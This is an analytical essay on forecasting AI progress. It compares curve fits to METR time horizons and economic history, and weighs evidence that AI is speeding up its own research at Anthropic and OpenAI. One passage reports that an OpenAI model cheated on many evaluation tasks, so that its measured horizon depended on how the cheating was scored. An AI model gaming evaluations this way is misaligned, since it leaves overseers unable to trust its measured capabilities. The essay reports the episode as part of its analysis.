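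Early on, the three curves are nearly identical. A logistic at a twentieth of its ceiling still grows at 95% of its initial rate. Even at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed. A hyperbola with *k* = 1 that is a hundred years from its singularity grows by 1% a year, and ten years later by 1.1%. Distinguishing that from a constant rate would take measurements far more precise than any in this field. METR (2026) gives the error on its time horizons as about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent AI models. A single measurement with that much error couldn't distinguish an exponential from a logistic already halfway to its ceiling.

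The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is also less certain than the quality of the fit suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* gives a version that reaches infinity around 2100, with *k* = 1.17, and fits the population data reasonably well. But it implies that the population is now growing by about 1.6% a year, almost twice the actual rate. The original curve has the same fault, which is harder to see in this version because the date is further away.

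### One smooth curve or several straight lines

Economic output gives a longer record, and two economists have interpreted it in incompatible ways. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of world product with three exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. On a logarithmic axis, the fitted curve is a series of straight lines joined by bends. The sharpness of each bend depends on how the new activity relates to the old. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, while industry needed farming's products, so the transition to industry was smoother.

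Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and a hundredth of that time is about ten weeks. Output has also grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so a mode that multiplies it by a few hundred would have only one or two doublings left. The evidence is weak because three modes have only two transitions between them, and a trend line through two points isn't very reliable.

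Roodman fitted a hyperbola to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On this curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which makes *k* about 1.8. He added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death, hoping they would make the infinity avoidable, but they made almost no difference in 10,000 simulated histories starting from 2019. The median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

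That probability assumes the formula is right, which Roodman tested. He fitted the formula to the data up to each point in turn, simulated what should come next, and checked where the true figure fell among the simulations. If the formula were right, the results would be scattered evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The formula predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much over the past thirty years. Hanson's account predicts the 19th-century misses, since the start of a new mode would look like that. The recent misses suggest that the feedback has weakened. For most of history more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, but over the last century people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children.

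### The time-horizon trend

The same choice of curves arises with METR's time-horizon data, which span years instead of millennia. Kwa and colleagues got their doubling time of seven months by fitting an exponential to the 50% horizons of leading AI models. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejected a logistic because growth hadn't slowed, and because with data from only the left-hand side of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data enormously change the estimated ceiling. That instability is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but the ceiling could still be near, because a logistic barely slows until it gets close.

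Fits that start later give shorter doubling times. On its enlarged set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On the old tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the test, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

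Either a hyperbola or two exponentials joined somewhere in 2024 would produce a doubling time that gets shorter the later the fit starts. Hanson and Roodman disagree about which kind of curve fits the economic data, even with thousands of years of growth to study, while METR's data cover only seven years.

The choice of curve matters a lot, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose the 50% horizon is 12 hours today and the milestone is 167 hours, or a month of full-time human work. The milestone is then 3.8 doublings away. The logistic curves below all start with a doubling time of about three and a half months.

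| Curve | Horizon after 7 months | Months to reach 167 hours | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 24 hours | 27 | keeps growing |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.5 months | 48 hours | 13 | keeps growing |
| Superexponential, first doubling 3.5 months, each 10% shorter than the last | 52 hours | 11.5 | infinite after 35 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 46 hours | 14 | 1,000 hours |
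| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | 41 hours | 22 | 200 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | 35 hours | never | 100 hours |

After seven months, a measurement of 35 hours with a factor-of-two error would be compatible with every row of the table. By then, the fastest curve is less than five months from the milestone, and the slowest logistic curve never reaches it.

### A horizon that becomes infinite

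The superexponential row belongs to the hyperbolic family, with *k* at about 6.6. It follows one of the options in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The blogger titotal attacked that option in a long critique in June 2025. Two of the complaints were that *AI 2027* gave little theoretical or empirical justification for making each doubling 10% shorter than the last, and that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

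The arithmetic supports the second complaint. If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 3.5/0.1 = 35 months, whatever the starting horizon. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the work-month milestone by only 11 months and doesn't change when the horizon becomes infinite. The rate at which doubling times shrink matters far more. At 5% per doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, and METR's error bars are much too wide to distinguish 5% from 10%.

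The authors conceded some of titotal's points but kept the superexponential. Their updated model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), argues that some AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length and so have an infinite horizon, which an exponential can never reach. The authors admit that this depends on how a horizon is defined, and users of the model can choose an exponential or even a slower curve.

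If AI does surpass people at tasks of every length, the argument shows that the trend must steepen at some point, but not that the steepening has begun or that it takes the form of a steady 10%. The trend could stay exponential up to a horizon of several years and only then steepen, and the data so far would look the same.

A contributor to the forum thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a more specific reason to expect an infinite horizon, based on *b*, the exponent that sets the steepness of METR's logistic curve. If an AI has a 95% chance of success on one-minute tasks and *b* is 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 134 minutes. Halving *b* while keeping that success rate the same squares the number of minutes, giving a horizon of about 18,000 minutes, or 300 hours. If *b* fell steadily to zero, the horizon would become infinite on a definite date.

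The contributor thinks such an infinity is plausible but calls the evidence noisy. The downward trend in *b* across companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added to the data.

METR's later figures don't support the idea that *b* is falling. If it were, the 80% horizon should drop further behind the 50% horizon. In the data that Metavert reproduces, the 50% horizon was 6 times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 10 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and less than 6 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. This looks like scatter around a constant *b*. The rapid growth in horizons over the past two years therefore seems to come from AI models getting better at tasks of all lengths, which could continue without the horizon ever becoming infinite.

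### A sigmoid and the models that came next

Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

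That comparison favours the logistic because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR's fit minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, which is 17 minutes, counts far more than getting GPT-2's two seconds wrong by a factor of ten. Their curve therefore mostly describes the last few models. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and their own results show how unfair it can be. A more flexible exponential that they fitted to METR's raw pass-and-fail data scored 2,875, over eight times worse than METR's exponential, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case.

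Newer models give a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. METR's figures on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. Ge and colleagues left it out, although METR had added it seven weeks before the paper's date. Its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that score alone can't rule out a ceiling near 200. METR then changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure by 55%, so a fair test using the new figures has to raise the ceiling by a similar amount, to a little over 300 minutes.

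All five of the later models in Metavert's table are above even this adjusted ceiling. GPT-5.4, the lowest, is at 5.7 hours, or about 340 minutes. Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, though the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about at the ceiling. Mythos Preview is at 17.4 hours, with a lower end of 8.5 hours. The plateau the curve implied didn't happen. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this forecast first among premature sigmoids, ahead of repeated official predictions that growth in solar power was about to level off.

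Ge and colleagues also proposed a richer explanation, which has held up better. They treat an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, each following its own logistic curve: the base model's ability and reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When abilities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new one can keep the horizon growing while an older one flattens. But the growth rate drops each time an ability levels off, and exponential growth ends if nobody adds another. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

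This version gives nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the models that contradicted the simple sigmoid don't count against it. Readings from the second half of 2026 could test it, but METR's series has no reliable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that its result depended on how METR scored the cheating. R&D World reports estimates of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. One more doubling after Opus 4.6 would have put the trend at about 24 hours by then. Depending on the scoring, the same AI model can therefore support a plateau, an exponential or something much faster, and METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

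Indirect evidence counts against a plateau. Converting from ECI scores, Naam estimates that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, has an 80% horizon more than three times as long as Mythos Preview's. This assumes that the old relation between ECI scores and horizons still holds.

Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was also plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, which they did. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps the disclaimer but replaces the question in the title with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Given the new models, that statement has less support than the question had.

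### What can tell the curves apart

Since several curves fit any short record, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. An accurate forecast of data that nobody had when they drew the curve is much stronger evidence. Roodman's test and the check of the simple sigmoid against newer models both worked this way. Such tests can only distinguish between curves once they differ by more than the measurement error, which takes well over seven months in the illustrative table.

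A test for superexponential growth has to check whether the doubling time is shrinking, because that distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, instead proposes checking whether the acceleration is increasing, which is also true of an ordinary exponential. He reports that his detector works well on simulated data.

Passing such tests isn't enough either. The population formula predicted the world's population well for over thirty years after publication, but its later predictions were badly wrong. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's present trend is seven years old, the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. In 1960, when the population trend was about 2,000 years old, the same rule would have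 given a 0.4% chance that the acceleration would end within eight years, yet the growth rate had peaked by 1968. One failure doesn't refute a rule about averages, but it does show that a trend's long record is weak evidence that it will continue when the cause of the growth changes.

The post presents the rule as a last resort and recommends working from the process behind the trend. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people who can still catch the disease gives the ceiling on cases long before growth in cases slows. For population, the process was births and deaths. A demographer who followed birth rates could have noticed the end of the acceleration about 25 years earlier than someone who compared the total population with the curve.

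For AI, the candidate causes are fairly clear, and each suggests a different curve. If money, chips and researchers keep growing at constant rates, and each doubling of the horizon keeps requiring the same multiple of them, the result is an exponential. If any of those inputs runs short, growth slows, as on a logistic curve. If AI does more and more of the research, doubling times can shrink, as on a hyperbola. The *AI Futures* model includes all three possibilities. When its developers revised how it represents AI's contribution to research, its forecast for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, and they say this revision changed their views more than all the new data did.

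The explanation for shrinking doubling times would therefore depend on what had happened to the inputs. If companies had also accelerated their spending on computing power, that could explain the bend, and the curve would straighten once spending stopped accelerating. If spending had grown no faster than before, something else would have to explain the extra speed, and AI's own contribution to research would be an obvious candidate.

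## Rival readings of where the breakthrough lies

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies started training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer it. They also trained larger models and handed more of their own research to AI. Because these changes came almost together, people who study the period disagree about where the breakthrough lies. Some put it in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Others put it in late 2025, when they think AI began to speed up its own development. A more deflationary view is that one unusually large model produced most of the apparent acceleration in 2026. Some sceptics think the breakthrough hasn't happened, because today's systems still lack something essential.

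### Two straight lines

The most careful statistical case for a 2024 breakthrough comes from Epoch AI, which in an April 2026 report fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The slowest curve was a single straight line through all the models, and the fastest was a hyperbola. Another, which Epoch called the reasoning split, had one straight line for the reasoning models and a separate one for the rest.

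Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process, continuing to the end of the data. The main score was the typical size of the errors over the six months after each cut-off.

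Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the lowest error on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models start above the other models' line and then improve roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases, and its broad conclusions held.

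Several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well, and a six-month forecast can't separate them from a straight line. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an index is rising by 14 points a year and that this rate increases steadily by 4 points each year. After six months the index is only half a point above a straight line with the same starting slope, too little to notice. After two years it is 8 points above. Epoch concluded that progress had accelerated but that it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate.

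WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that showed no sign of acceleration; a single straight line predicted it best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't been training for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Those subjects are best suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a grader rewards its successes. The 2024 acceleration may therefore have been limited to tasks that developers could grade automatically.

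OpenAI's internal measurements also support the 2024 date. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. The two had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, as seems likely, the 22-point gap equals more than four doublings of the time horizon, at Epoch's rate of five points per doubling. Lorica credits much of the gap to reinforcement learning. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little different from that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between those two models must have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

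The break in 2024 looks real, but its cause is less certain than the label "reasoning models" suggests. Epoch points out that developers also began using more reinforcement learning, and more computing power for each answer, within the same few months. The reasoning split is also of limited use for forecasting. Nobody could have drawn its second line until several reasoning models existed, so it would not help predict the next break.

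### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The claim that AI is now speeding up its own development depends mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and counts of the code Anthropic's staff produced. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

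METR's main published measurement is how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rise. Since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on this and evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

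The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. What counts as an equal step on the ECI is a convention, so "twice as fast" partly depends on the choice of scale, which could overstate or understate the speedup. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez notes METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't sped up much, even though AI has started solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

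To credit the acceleration to AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It was confident that growth in training compute hadn't sped up. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits, because the scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI, so that help multiplied it by roughly 1.7.

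METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If they contributed much to the acceleration when it began, the improvement in Claude's coding that same month is weaker evidence, and so is the argument from timing. The 80% is a judgement about October 2026, and most of the evidence for it is secret.

Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant. One researcher quoted by Rodriguez described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. This human involvement explains how the company could be moving twice as fast even though AI agents had barely improved on the existing record in METR's contest to speed up the training of a small model. The Decoder points out that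 the contest measured only AI working alone, although people and AI most commonly work together.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

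Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

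*My picture of the present in AI*, which gives an earlier and lower estimate, explains why a large speedup in engineering produces only a small speedup in overall AI progress. Engineering is only part of the research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. By that estimate, making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

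The same reasoning gives a rough check on METR's figure. Suppose the dilution works as a constant power, so that a speed-up of *s* in engineering multiplies overall progress by *s*ᵃ. The figures above put *a* between 0.30 and 0.39. A true twelvefold speed-up would multiply overall progress by 2.1 to 2.6. A speed-up of about four to six times would be enough to produce the 1.7 implied by METR's 80%. Anthropic's staff could therefore be overstating their speed-up by a factor of two or three without contradicting METR. The calculation treats self-reported productivity as engineering speed, and it would fail if experiments became a bottleneck, but it shows that the large numbers from the polls are compatible with the modest one from the benchmarks.

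### Evidence that nobody outside can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team.

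Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially valuable and that publishing them would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" of a speed-up there is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much". The article also reports criticism that METR is less independent than a bank examiner because it depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

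METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to signs that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

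The possibility of a slow start matters because METR's result looks weaker when it includes models from all developers, with the estimate falling from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the comparison with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

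Anthropic had committed to extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose the threshold to trigger precautions, and no published evidence suggests that AI research changes abruptly at a factor of 2, so it shouldn't be confused with the critical threshold in the takeoff story. Whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself is a separate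 question, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### OpenAI's loss record

A second acceleration appears in pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

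The factor of seven depends heavily on a long plateau. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by about 0.08. The slower of the two fitted lines falls by only about 0.09 over the four years before the break, so nearly all the progress in that period came at the beginning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were at most about 15 months apart, so the early pace was at least 0.064 a year. The pace in 2026 is at most about two and a half times that.

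An account of the record therefore has to explain both why OpenAI's pretraining stalled and why it recovered. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept having ideas. The company fixed the problem around March 2026, with a model codenamed Spud, and could then apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of spare computing power all at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which was enough time for another very large training run. gw presents this as the explanation that any claim about AI's contribution has to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

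OpenAI's account is similar. A footnote to Pachocki's article attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI has first-hand knowledge and no obvious reason to play down AI's role, since it wants to show that AI can do research.

The plateau may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and an improved model can have the same loss per token as its predecessor. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this, but agrees that the sample of code was small.

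*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added Anthropic's loss curve in December, and it also declines. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the early scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The loss record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has started to improve quickly again at OpenAI, but weak evidence that AI is the reason. Pachocki argues for a larger effect in the future. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematics once the company moved to one with a loss of about 0.76, and he thinks a similar surge of ideas could reach pretraining research as soon as 2027.

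### One very large model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the main reason to doubt that the whole trend has steepened. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the error of the old trend.

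The obvious explanation is the model's size. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If Anthropic spent unusually heavily on one training run, progress could slow again as spending returned to trend. This is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company's training compute can grow at a constant average rate even if individual runs are well above or below the trend.

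Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that AI had helped enough to explain Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had reported a median productivity gain of 2x from Opus 4.6 in February, and an average of 4x from Mythos. Todd was sceptical of the absolute numbers because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because Mythos couldn't have helped with the research that went into its own training, and its help to Anthropic's staff can only show up in later models.

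Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for a single step than it looks. It scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance Anthropic's frontier, which is why Anthropic excludes it when calculating how much the slope has changed. Its return to the old trend line suggests that whatever made Mythos better didn't carry over to a model from a smaller series, as we'd expect if the cause was size. But the trend in a company's best models can steepen even if its cheaper models don't improve as fast.

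Models that Anthropic hasn't released are more informative. METR had scores for three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. The slope ratio was about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, before METR added newer internal models, and 1.9 afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a step and nothing else changed. The later models rule out the pure form of that story. If there had been only a single step, their scores would have followed a line parallel to the old one, and adding them would have lowered the estimated ratio.

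Toby Ord's analysis still supports a milder version. He allows for a one-off jump from Mythos Preview's larger training run and finds that the rest of the line is about 1.4 times as steep as before. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers comes from a different calculation. The table below shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be under each account. It assumes that the old trend was 13.6 points a year and that any change in slope began in October 2025. The size of the jump is chosen so that both accounts with a jump match Mythos Preview.

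| Points above the old trend | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, old slope | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Smaller step, slope 1.4 times as steep | 5.8 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| No step, slope 1.9 times as steep | 6.1 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 24.5 |

In April 2026 nobody could have told the three accounts apart. By October the two remaining accounts differ by less than 4 points, which is small given that the interval for the estimated slope ratio on this scale runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The gap reaches 10 points by October 2027.

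In Rodriguez's account, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that wasn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to someone who trusts METR's judgement, but it gives nobody else a way to check whether Ord is right.

The scale itself is also open to some doubt. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with only sparse links to Epoch's public data. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's. Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which Mythos Preview is not far off the public ECI trend.

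### Something still missing

Other sceptics accept most of these measurements but think they track the wrong thing. They believe progress on present lines will never produce a machine that can replace people, because current systems lack some human ability. They most often name continual learning or learning from little data as the missing ability.

A system with continual learning would keep improving at its job while doing it. Developers fix a language model's parameters when they finish training it, so whatever the model works out during a session is lost afterwards unless someone saves it as notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this loss was a major obstacle to replacing office workers, because their value comes largely from the context they build up and the mistakes they learn from. Language models also need far more data than people do. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion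 tokens, whereas by common estimates a child hears something like 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly a ten-thousandth as many.

Marcus is one of the clearest current defenders of the view that something is missing, although he names a different ingredient. He thinks language models need to be combined with symbolic tools, which are conventional programs that follow explicit rules. He says the recent gains from such tools vindicate this hybrid approach and don't prove that companies can keep scaling language models. He sees no evidence that Mythos is an important step towards broad superintelligence. One ordinary task he says it cannot do is watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

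If Marcus is right about the tools, developers have already started adding the ingredient he says is missing, and it works. That supports his case against pure scaling but undermines the more common conclusion that superintelligence must be far away. He was writing in May 2026, before that summer's models and METR's report.

Naam answers the newer results with his data from inside the companies. He argues that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. He doesn't identify a missing ingredient, but slow growth is what one would expect if something were missing. Growth would also look slow if researchers were delegating harder work, and it is difficult to tell these explanations apart without a fixed set of real tasks.

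The claim about learning from little data has become weaker in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions or stated goals, and it must work out the rules by trial and error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the test. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder, and by November thezvi had reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. These systems may still need far more text than a child does to learn a language, but once trained, they can learn the rules of a new environment from little experience. The test doesn't measure continual learning well, because it doesn't require a system to retain anything over months of work.

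Patel's objection therefore holds up better, although according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he was among the people who revised their timelines after METR's report. METR's evidence is also a problem for anyone who infers that takeoff is distant because an ingredient is missing. An AI doesn't need continual learning to help researchers discover how to achieve it. If current systems really have doubled the pace of research, somebody will find the missing ingredient sooner, unless finding it takes a kind of insight that faster coding and more experiments don't help with.

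### Observations that would separate them

Companies can't raise reinforcement learning's share of their computing power indefinitely. If the faster progress since 2024 came from reasoning models and the training behind them, progress should slow again when that share stops rising, even as AI takes over more of the research. Scores on tests like WeirdML should also keep following their earlier trend until developers train for that kind of problem.

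If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should accelerate each time a company's researchers get a better internal model, even if staff and compute grow no faster than before. The cleanest test would be a company whose researchers had to work without its best model for several months, for safety reasons or because of a fault. Their progress should slow, and the other explanations give no reason to expect that.

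If the jump was a one-off effect of model size, Anthropic's next few models should stay a constant distance above the old AECI line. The next sudden rise should then come with the next unusually large training run, no matter who does it or how little AI contributed to the research.

If an essential ingredient is missing, benchmark scores should keep climbing while agents continue to fail at jobs that take months. Unlike a new employee, an agent should be no better at the work in its sixth month on a project than in its first week. When somebody supplies the ingredient, agents should abruptly start improving with experience and completing these long jobs, with no corresponding jump in training compute or fall in pretraining loss.

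## Whether human evolution shows a threshold of general intelligence

People who expect one missing ingredient to transform AI often cite human evolution as a precedent. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor five to seven million years ago. Humans have since landed on the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for ants. Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that this difference is evidence of a critical threshold in intelligence.

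### The argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, present the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts. Humans have no extra engineering module that would explain the moon landing.
2. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger.
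3. Brains in the human line grew and improved gradually, in many small steps.
4. The difference in achievement is vast, and it opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.
5. So intelligence has at least one critical threshold.
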